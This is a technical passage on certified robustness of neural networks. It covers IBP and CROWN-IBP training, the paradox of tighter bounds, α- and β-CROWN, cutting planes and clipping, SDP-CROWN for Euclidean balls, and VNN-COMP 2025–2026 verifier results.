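IBP training reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave an error of 16.66%, while IBP training gave 29.84% at 2/255 and 50.51% at 8/255. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64-by-64 pixels, IBP training raised the error on unperturbed images from 48.84% to 84.04%. The verified error at 1/255 was 93.87%, which is better than the 99.9% error from always guessing the same one of 1,000 classes but is of little practical use.

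### Adding CROWN to the loss

IBP training can be unstable, since the bounds are loosest at the beginning, when the network most needs a useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced IBP's margin bound in the loss with a weighted average,

(1 − β) × (IBP's bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP's bound).

CROWN-IBP trains on a weighted average of the IBP and CROWN-IBP lower bounds, which is sound because both bounds are sound. Its single CROWN pass takes little enough compute to repeat at every training step. Training usually started with β, the weight on the CROWN-IBP bound, at 1 and lowered it to 0 as the perturbation radius ε grew, so that the tighter bound could stabilize early training before IBP replaced it. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, β stayed at 1 throughout.

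The table compares verified errors, all computed from bounds without an exact solver. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the IBP networks, and the middle column gives the best result they obtained.

| Test set and radius | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | IBP, retrained | CROWN-IBP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 55.19% | 46.03% |
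| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.52% | 70.81% | 66.94% |

The weight κ sets the balance between ordinary error and verified error. At 8/255, lowering κ from 1 to ½ during training gave an ordinary error of 45.47% and a verified error of 69.55%, while keeping κ at 0 gave 54.02% and 66.94%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran tighter verifiers on networks that they had trained with IBP. One would expect these verifiers to prove more. They proved less, and at large radii almost nothing:

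| Test set and radius | Verified error with IBP | With CROWN | With Wong and Kolter's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

The small network shows one way this can happen. At w = 0 and ε = 0.3, both pre-activations range from −0.3 to 0.3. CROWN's lower line again allows negative values of h1, here down to −0.3, so its bound on the margin is 0.40, while IBP's is 0.70 and exact. The retrained network's certified radius is 1 with IBP and 0.5 with CROWN, so replacing IBP with CROWN can reduce the certified radius of a network trained for IBP.

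### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Although tight bounds are good for verification, training on them often produces networks that are harder to verify. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five kinds of bound and verified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the bound used to train it. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of verified accuracy against radius.

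| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Verified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

(hBox treats affine layers and stable neurons exactly and falls back on intervals for unstable neurons. The CROWN-IBP row uses that bound alone, without the shift to IBP that Zhang and colleagues recommend.)

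Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best network for the tighter bound has at least as high a verified accuracy as the best network for the looser one. hBox is always tighter than IBP, yet training with hBox gave a worse network, so gradient descent must have failed to find the better ones.

They attribute this to two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity, which means that a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. CROWN's bound can jump when a neuron's range changes from mostly positive to mostly negative, because the slope of the lower line switches from 1 to 0. hBox's bound can jump when a neuron becomes unstable. On the original small network, hBox's bound falls from 0.5 to 0 as ε passes 0.25. The gradient describes the bound only on the near side of a jump, so gradient descent cannot take into account the bound's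 value on the far side.

The second is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. CROWN's upper lines have slope u/(u − l), and because u − l depends on the weights, its bounds involve ratios of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

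Both problems appear in the small network when w varies at ε = 0.3:

| w | IBP's bound | CROWN's bound | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Starting from w = 1, training on IBP's bound lowers w and makes the network more robust. CROWN's bound is tighter at w = 1, but it rises with w, so training on it raises w to 1.5. At that point both neurons become stable, so CROWN's bound is exact, and it stays at 0.40 for every larger w. The more robust networks are at lower w, past a dip in CROWN's bound near w = 0.58 and a jump in the bound from 0.40 to 0.70 just below w = 0.

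Five kinds of bound are too few to separate the effects of continuity and sensitivity, but Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They made two looser versions of IBP. One loosened the bounds by a constant amount, and the other by a varying amount that never exceeded the constant but introduced jumps. With few jumps, the tighter, discontinuous version trained slightly better networks (81.8% verified accuracy against 80.0%). With a thousand times as many jumps, the discontinuous version's accuracy fell to 57.0%, although its bounds were still tighter than those of the continuous version. This is good evidence that discontinuity alone can badly harm training. They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions outperformed IBP.

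In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep CROWN's bound, which they call DeepPoly, and average the training loss over small random changes to the weights. Averaging turns jumps in the loss into slopes and makes shallow dips shallower. They verified every network with the same complete verifier, MN-BAB, so differences between training methods can't be due to the use of different verifiers.

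With ordinary gradients on a small network, IBP still gave higher verified accuracy than CROWN's bound at every radius. With smoothing, CROWN's bound did better at small radii, reaching 38.95% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 37.69% for ordinary IBP training. At 8/255, IBP was still better, with 25.72% compared with 22.19%. A faster version of the smoothing worked on larger networks. On one with 1.25 million parameters, it reached 59.34% at 2/255, compared with 56.36% for the best IBP-based method on the same architecture. The networks with the highest verified accuracy have about 17 million parameters, and using CROWN's bounds throughout their training still takes too much computation.

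The paradox is also weaker at small radii. On a five-layer network at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues got 53.16% by training on CROWN's bound without smoothing, against 45.36% for plain IBP. This fits with Zhang and colleagues keeping β = 1 at that radius.

### What IBP training does to the weights

Smooth optimisation explains why gradient descent can improve IBP's bound, but not how a network's intervals become tight. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define a network's tightness as the width of the true output range divided by the width of IBP's range. (Jovanović and colleagues use the word for a property of the relaxation.) A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact. The original small network has a tightness of 0.5 while both neurons are on, because the true radius of the margin is 2ε and IBP's is 4ε.

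For a network of two linear layers, IBP is provably exact if and only if all paths from any given input to any given output contribute with the same sign. In the small network, the two paths from x2 to the margin both contribute positively. The two paths from x1 contribute w and −w, which have opposite signs unless w is 0.

This condition severely limits what a network can compute. When one hidden neuron connects two inputs to two outputs, the sign of each path is the product of its two weights' signs. The product of all four path signs includes each weight's sign twice, so it is always positive, and any three of the path signs determine the fourth. If two pixels both raise the score for "cat" and the first also raises the score for "dog", then the second must raise the score for "dog" too. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 path signs can be chosen independently.

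Randomly initialised networks are far from meeting this condition. With 500 hidden neurons between two random linear layers, the expected tightness is about 0.056, so IBP's range is about 18 times too wide. Tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the width and falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove, under some assumptions on the gradients, that IBP training increases tightness in linear networks, and they measured the same effect in ReLU networks. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, IBP training produced a tightness of 0.803 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255, compared with 0.001 and 0.007 for adversarial training.

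These figures help explain the earlier table, in which IBP fell well short of the exact solver at 2/255 but not at 8/255. With a larger training radius, loose bounds increase the training loss more, so training removes more of the conflicting paths. It also removes more of what the network could have used to tell images apart, which lowers ordinary accuracy.

In these experiments, IBP-verified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though extra layers normally help a network fit its data. Extra width kept helping, but only a little. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18%.

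### Training on less than the whole box

Training with exact interval bounds lowers accuracy so much that a looser requirement may work better. Later methods use losses that are no longer sound upper bounds on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier still has to prove every case after training.

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2023, first runs PGD to find a bad input and then applies IBP only to a small box around it, with radius λε for some λ below 1. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS combines the two ideas. MTL-IBP, by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues, is the simplest. Its loss is

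(1 − τ) × (loss on PGD's input) + τ × (IBP's worst-case loss).

On the four-layer network at 2/255, SABR reached 57.7% verified accuracy with a tightness of 0.182, while IBP training reached 51.3% with a tightness of 0.803. Mao and colleagues gradually reduced λ and found that both ordinary and verified accuracy rose until tightness fell below 0.5, at λ = 0.4. Full IBP training therefore makes the bounds tighter at this radius than a good verifier requires.

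Comparing these methods is harder than it looks, because each paper tuned its own method more carefully than the older ones. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained all of them on the same seven-layer architecture, tuned each one and verified the results with MN-BAB. Their results on CIFAR-10, published at a conference in 2025, are:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Verified accuracy, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Verified accuracy, 8/255 |
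| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

The same architecture reaches 91.27% with standard training. At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on plain IBP by 8 points in verified accuracy and 11 in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the newer methods recover some ordinary accuracy, but their verified accuracy is practically the same as plain IBP's. CROWN-IBP, which had beaten IBP at 8/255 in 2019, now trails it by almost 3 points.

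Careful tuning accounts for part of the apparent progress. It raised plain IBP at 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99%, which cut MTL-IBP's lead from 10.4 points to 8.4. The best verified accuracy in the benchmark is 14 points higher than the 2018 exact-solver results of Gowal and colleagues at 2/255, but only about 3 points higher at 8/255. The benchmark covers IBP-based methods and leaves out some competitors, such as networks built from distance functions instead of weighted sums.

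Work in 2026 still builds on IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) draws on multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation, which tunes training settings for several goals at once. This suits certified training because there is a trade-off between ordinary and verified accuracy.

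### Networks trained without such a loss

IBP's success depends almost entirely on control over training. If a network has already been trained in the standard way or on adversarial examples, IBP's intervals will probably be useless at these radii. A tightness of 0.001 means that IBP's range is about a thousand times too wide.

Stronger verifiers may also fail on such a network. *CTBENCH* includes seven-layer networks trained on inputs generated by PGD, and MN-BAB proved none of the first ten images when given 1,000 seconds for each. The benchmark therefore lists the networks' verified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten failures are weak evidence for that figure, because they would not be surprising even if MN-BAB could prove a fifth of all images. They do show that verification is impractical when each image takes that long.

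Those networks may still be robust. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network classified 88.67% of the unperturbed images correctly and 72.41% under strong attacks, compared with 78.82% and 67.69% for MTL-IBP's network. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it, and almost every image remains undecided. A developer has to choose between higher accuracy in both tests and proofs for 64% of inputs.

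The difficulty is less severe for small networks and small radii. On a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, Mao, Müller and colleagues found that training for tight intervals reduced verified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and began to improve it only at about 0.01. Tight intervals are not essential at 2/255 either. COLT, a 2020 training method that uses no interval bounds, produced a four-layer network with a tightness of 0.009 and a verified accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 51.3% from IBP training on the same architecture. IBP would prove almost nothing about the COLT network, so proofs about it require a stronger verifier.

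## Better slopes, extra constraints and case splitting after CROWN

CROWN sets each neuron's lower slope by a fixed rule. Better slopes tighten the bound, but relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight it can get. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identified that limit and measured how far it falls short of exact answers. Later methods optimise the slopes to approach the limit, then use extra constraints and case splitting to get past it.

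### The triangle relaxation and its limit

Wong and Kolter started from a linear programme that replaces the ReLU of every unstable neuron with a triangle. This *triangle relaxation* keeps both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, whereas CROWN has to choose one lower line.

At ε = 0.44, the linear programme for the small network has a minimum of 0.012, while the true minimum margin is 0.12. The programme reaches its minimum at the input (0.44, −0.44), where z1 = 0 and z2 = 0.88. There h1 is correctly 0, but h2 is 0.988 instead of the network's 0.88, so all of the error comes from the second neuron. The programme's minimum falls to zero at ε = (3 + √17)/16, or about 0.445, so no method that relies on these triangles alone can certify a larger radius on this network.

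Salman and colleagues show that this limit applies to a family of methods that includes Wong and Kolter's bound, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. They also prove that taking the dual of the original problem, with the true ReLUs in place of the triangles, doesn't escape the limit, because it gives exactly the same bound as the triangles do. The same result holds for most other common activation functions and their relaxations.

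To measure the remaining gap, they also needed the tightest values of l and u that the triangles allow, which meant solving two linear programmes for every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives the share of MNIST test images for which there was no proof, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit. Where it ran out of time, the true error lies in the range shown.

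| Training and radius | Wong and Kolter's bound | Linear programme | Exact solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16–13.48% |
| Standard, 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 33.09% | 23.29% | 6.11–11.38% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% |
| Wong and Kolter's, 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |
| Wong and Kolter's, 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% |

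The linear programme closes at most 40% of the gap between Wong and Kolter's bound and the true error in the first row, and at most about a quarter in the fourth. It closes 95% of the gap on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method at a radius of 0.3, but that network misclassifies 39% of the unperturbed images, so its tight bounds have little practical value.

Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest adversarial changes that PGD found, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's, and on CIFAR-10 they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Some of this gap may arise because PGD can miss the smallest adversarial change. On another MNIST network, PGD gave an error of 11.51%, while the exact solver found enough counterexamples to raise it to 14.36%.

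They list several sources of the looseness. Each triangle ignores how the neurons in a layer vary together, loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later layers, and every unstable neuron adds some error. They suggest combining the relaxation with branch and bound to reduce the error from unstable neurons.

### Optimising the slopes: α-CROWN

Solving linear programmes takes far too long for large networks, but a backward pass with well-chosen slopes can get close to the same bound. Kaidi Xu and colleagues introduced α-CROWN in 2021 to find such slopes. It gives each unstable neuron its own lower line h ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1, and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent:

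1. Start with CROWN's slopes and compute the bound on the margin.
2. Use backpropagation to find how the bound changes with each α.
3. Move every α a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and return it to the range from 0 to 1 if it has left.
4. Compute the new bound and repeat until it is above zero or stops improving.

In the small network, only the slope of h1 matters, because h2 has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line. Let s be the slope of that upper line. For any α, the substitution gives

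m ≥ (α − s)·x1 + (α + s)·x2 + 1 + s·l.

When α is above s, raising it by a small amount δ raises the right-hand side at the centre by 0.5δ, but also raises the possible loss from moving the inputs by 2εδ. If ε is above 0.25, the loss outweighs the gain, so α should be lower. When α is below s, the coefficient of x1 is negative. Raising α then shrinks the size of one coefficient by as much as it increases the other, so the possible loss stays the same while the gain is still 0.5δ. The best slope is therefore α = s, which is Fast-Lin's choice.

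At ε = 0.44, s is about 0.784. With steps of 0.2 times the gradient, the ascent goes as follows:

| Step | α | Bound on the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (CROWN) | 1 | −0.070 |
| 1 | 0.924 | −0.041 |
| 2 | 0.848 | −0.012 |
| 3 | 0.772 | 0.006 |

The third step proves that the prediction cannot change, although α has slightly overshot its best value. At α = s, the bound would be 0.012, the same as the linear programme's minimum. Optimising the slope raises the certified radius from CROWN's 0.417 to about 0.445.

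Every bound in the table is sound, including the negative ones, because any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. A poor gradient step can loosen the bound but cannot make it wrong, so the program can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far.

The best slope for a neuron also depends on the quantity being bounded. At ε = 0.3, the best slope for h1 is 0.917 when the margin is h1 − h2 + 1. When the margin is h1 + 0.05, the best slope is 0, which gives a bound of 0.05, matching IBP's and tighter than CROWN's. A fixed rule based only on l and u chooses the same slope for both margins, so it cannot be right for both.

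In deeper networks, optimising the slopes also affects the pre-activation bounds. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes α-CROWN as a recursion in which each layer's bounds come from an optimised pass through the layers before it, so each bound on a hidden neuron can have its own set of slopes. Even with the best slopes, α-CROWN's bound cannot exceed the minimum of the linear programme with the tightest pre-activation bounds.

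### Splitting neurons: β-CROWN

At ε = 0.48, the best slope gives a lower bound of −0.08 for the small network, although the true minimum is 0.04. Branch and bound can still decide such a problem by splitting an unstable neuron into "on" and "off" cases, as Reluplex does. If the bound is above zero in both cases, the property holds. Otherwise, the method splits another neuron in each undecided case and checks again.

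Here the neuron to split is the second one:

- If neuron 2 is on, then h2 = z2. With h1 ≥ z1, the margin is at least 1 + 2·x2, which is at least 0.04.
- If neuron 2 is off, then h2 = 0. With h1 ≥ z1, the margin is at least 1 + z1, which is at least 0.54.

Both numbers are positive, so one split proves the case.

These bounds use the fact that h2 is exactly linear in each case, but they still take the minimum over the whole perturbation set. The "off" case applies only to inputs with z2 ≤ 0. The lowest value of 1 + z1 occurs at (0.02, −0.48), where z2 = 0.5, so this input is outside the "off" case.

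β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, uses these conditions too. It assigns each split a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero upwards. For an "off" split, it adds β·z to the linear lower bound, and for an "on" split it subtracts β·z. The added term is never positive at inputs that belong to the case, so the bound stays valid there. At other inputs the term can be positive, which stops them from dragging the minimum down. In the "off" case above, β = 1 gives

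m ≥ 1 + z1 + z2 = 1 + 2·x1,

which is at least 1.04. This is the true minimum for that case.

Gradient ascent can adjust the multipliers and the slopes together, and every combination it tries gives a sound bound. When β-CROWN splits a case, the optimisation for the two new cases can start from the old case's multipliers. Chiu and colleagues, who use the same search with a different bound, say that a few optimisation steps per case are enough with this starting point.

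If we had split neuron 1 instead, the bound with the best multiplier would be −0.08 in both cases, the same as before the split. This is because h1 already has its correct value at the linear programme's minimum, so splitting neuron 1 corrects nothing. Verifiers use heuristics to choose which neuron to split, and a bad choice doubles the number of cases without improving the bound.

Splitting both neurons gives four cases, and the network is linear in each, but the multipliers are still needed. If neuron 1 is off and neuron 2 is on, the margin is 1 − z2, whose minimum over the whole perturbation set is −0.46. No neuron remains to split, so this case would stay undecided without multipliers. Adding β·z1 with β = 1 gives 1 + 2·x2, which is at least 0.04.

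The same reasoning makes the method complete. Once the search has split every unstable neuron, each case is a linear programme, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum. But the number of cases can double with every split. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a software guide for the type of aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. It describes β-CROWN as complete for piecewise-linear networks but warns of significant memory use and running time.

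Branch and bound can also split the inputs. At ε = 0.3, IBP's bound for the small network is −0.10. Dividing the range of x1 at 0.5 and running IBP on each half gives bounds of 0.2 for the lower half and 0.1 for the upper half. Both are positive, so two IBP runs prove that the prediction cannot change. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but an image has hundreds or thousands, and halving the range of one pixel usually changes the bounds very little. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

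### Cutting planes and clipping

Splitting gets past the triangle limit by adding cases. Another way is to add constraints that the triangles leave out. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this by tightening the relaxation of each neuron on its own. The triangle relates a neuron's output only to its pre-activation z, but z is a sum of several inputs, and a bound can use those inputs separately.

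For the small network at ε = 0.48, one such bound is

h2 ≤ x1 − 0.521·x2 + 0.23.

ReLU(x1 − x2) is a convex function of the inputs, so a linear function that is at or above it at the four corners of the box is at or above it throughout the box. This one is exact at three corners and too high at the fourth. Combined with h1 ≥ z1, it gives m ≥ 0.77 + 1.521·x2, which is at least 0.04, the true minimum of m. The same construction makes the bound exact for every ε above 0.25 on this network. On larger networks, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports that a fast algorithm using these inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method based on triangles.

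A constraint of this kind is called a cutting plane, or cut. It removes part of the relaxed region but keeps every state the real network can reach. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, can use cuts that involve many neurons at once. It gets them from a mixed-integer solver, which represents each neuron's on/off state by a variable equal to 0 or 1. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split. Its weakness is that it depends on the solver for suitable cuts. Chiu and colleagues left it out of their experiments on Euclidean perturbation sets because its procedure does not generate proper cuts for those sets.

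BICCOS, from 2024, derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Let p3 and p7 be 1 if neurons 3 and 7 are on and 0 if they are off. If the search has proved the property for every input with neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, no counterexample can have that combination, so all remaining cases can use the constraint p3 + (1 − p7) ≤ 1. In Chiu and colleagues' tests on 14 networks, BICCOS raised verified accuracy over β-CROWN by 0 to 1.5 percentage points. Those tests used Euclidean perturbation sets, and the gain may differ for the usual box.

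Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), use linear constraints to shrink the region that a case has to cover. The small network shows how this can rescue a poor split. At ε = 0.48, suppose that the search has split neuron 1, and consider the "off" case, where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Since x1 is at least 0.02, x2 can be at most −0.02. Since x2 is at least −0.48, x1 can be at most 0.48. The box for this case therefore shrinks to a quarter of its original area:

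| | Before clipping | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.48 |
| x2 | −0.48 to 0.48 | −0.48 to −0.02 |
| z2 | −0.46 to 1.46 | 0.04 to 0.96 |
| Bound on the margin | −0.08 | 0.04 |

Neuron 2 is now always on, so this case needs no further split. In the "on" case, the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 0 cuts off only a corner of the box and leaves the range of each input unchanged, so clipping does not help and the case still has to be split at neuron 2.

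In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of α,β-CROWN report that clipping reduced the problem size and total running time by over 50% in one application, verifying neural Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like measure that proves a controlled machine will settle into a steady state.

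### Round perturbation sets

The methods so far work best when the perturbation set is a box. The smallest box around a Euclidean ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners ρ√n from the centre. CROWN can still minimise its final linear function exactly over the ball. It loses precision earlier, because it draws each neuron's lines as if all the pre-activations could reach their extremes together.

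A layer of 100 neurons makes the loss easy to see. Let each neuron compute h_i = ReLU(x_i), let the inputs be centred at zero, and look for the largest possible sum of the outputs. Each x_i ranges from −ρ to ρ, so the upper line is h_i ≤ (x_i + ρ)/2, and

sum of h_i ≤ ½ × (sum of x_i) + 50ρ.

If the perturbation set is a box, the sum of the inputs can reach 100ρ, and the bound of 100ρ is exact. If the set is a ball, the sum can reach only 10ρ, which is also the true maximum, but the bound is 55ρ. Nearly all of the error is in the constant 50ρ, which allows every neuron to be far from its upper line at once.

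SDP-CROWN, which Hong-Ming Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, reduces this constant. SDP stands for semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that constrains whole matrices. Semidefinite programmes give tight bounds for Euclidean sets, but Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of these programmes at about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN uses the same mathematics to derive a formula that fits into CROWN's backward pass.

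The idea is to include the ball's own constraint with a multiplier λ. Inside the ball, λ(ρ² − sum of x_i²) is never negative, so adding it to the sum of the outputs can only raise the total. Since ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, this gives

sum of h_i ≤ ½ × (sum of x_i) + λρ² + sum of (|x_i|/2 − λx_i²).

The last bracket is at most 1/(16λ) for each neuron. With λ = 2.5/ρ, the constant is 2.5ρ + 2.5ρ = 5ρ instead of 50ρ, a reduction by a factor of √100 = 10. The whole bound is then 5ρ + 5ρ = 10ρ, which is exact. As with the slopes, every positive λ gives a sound bound, so we can search for the best one by gradient ascent.

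This works less well after a layer of weights, which generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses that ellipsoid in another whose axes line up with the coordinates. For example, if z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1·x2, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN encloses it in a circle that is ten times too wide in the narrow direction.

SDP-CROWN therefore works best on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. On one such MNIST network, it verified 81.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for β-CROWN. However, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants together was enough to verify 77.5%, so SDP-CROWN's high score is mostly due to the training.

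The 2026 method of Chiu and colleagues, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape by describing the pre-activations as Wx + b, where x lies in the ellipsoid from the previous layer. This description is exact for the first layer. The method also lets the slopes vary freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN.

Using the new description directly would require solving a large semidefinite programme. Chiu and colleagues replace its matrix condition with a stricter but simpler one that compares each diagonal entry with the sum of the other entries in its row. Any solution that meets the simpler condition also meets the original, so the bound remains sound. In convolutional layers, most of the matrix entries are zero, which keeps the computation manageable.

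The next table gives verified accuracy on the five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. The PGD column is an upper bound on verified accuracy, because no method can verify an image for which an attack succeeds.

| Network and Euclidean radius | PGD | Best earlier method | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, standard, 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
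| MNIST, adversarial, 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard, 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The abstract gives the improvement as "17% to 57.5%", which the results show are percentage points. With branch and bound, the improvement is 27 to 63.5 points. This second comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the best earlier method in four of the five rows was SDP-CROWN without branch and bound.

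The radii in this table are not comparable with those for boxes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image about 1.74 in Euclidean distance, which is 55 times the radius in the third row.

Without branch and bound, the affine-image method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks, compared with about 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN. β-CROWN took 104 to 147 seconds on average, with a limit of 150 seconds, so it often ran out of time.

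### Results from VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it leaves the task undecided. The organisers scale the scores so that the best verifier on each set of tasks gets 100.

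α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2026. The program combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN, cutting planes and, since 2025, clipping. The table shows the main track results for 2025 and 2026. The 2026 scores come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Verifier | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
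| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1725.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1055.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1149.5 |

In 2025, some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding, so the organisers published a second ranking that allowed a small tolerance. In that ranking, α,β-CROWN got the full 1,600 points and NeuralSAT got 1,360.1, and the order at the top stayed the same.

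In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks and also combines optimised ReLU slopes with branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. NeuralSAT solved almost as many tasks as PyRAT but finished behind it, probably because of penalties for some of its 94 incorrect or unsupported answers.

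A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much the later techniques contribute. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without case splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. Some of the difference arises because SuperSimple took part in fewer sets of tasks, 17 compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN by the organisers' count. The tasks are also harder than a random sample. For one set based on vision transformers, the proposers removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. The competition results therefore understate how often plain CROWN or α-CROWN is enough.

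Even α,β-CROWN leaves some practical cases undecided. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. He then built a competition benchmark from these networks. Half of the benchmark's tasks had taken between 10 and 1,000 seconds, and most of the rest had timed out.

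The timeouts were most common for the wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a radius of 2/255. α,β-CROWN verified 60.28% of the images for that network and timed out on 14.33%. For the narrower network, it verified 66.04% and timed out on 6.58%. If every undecided image were robust, the totals would be 74.61% for the wider network and 72.62% for the narrower one, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

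## Running the bounds on large networks and real hardware

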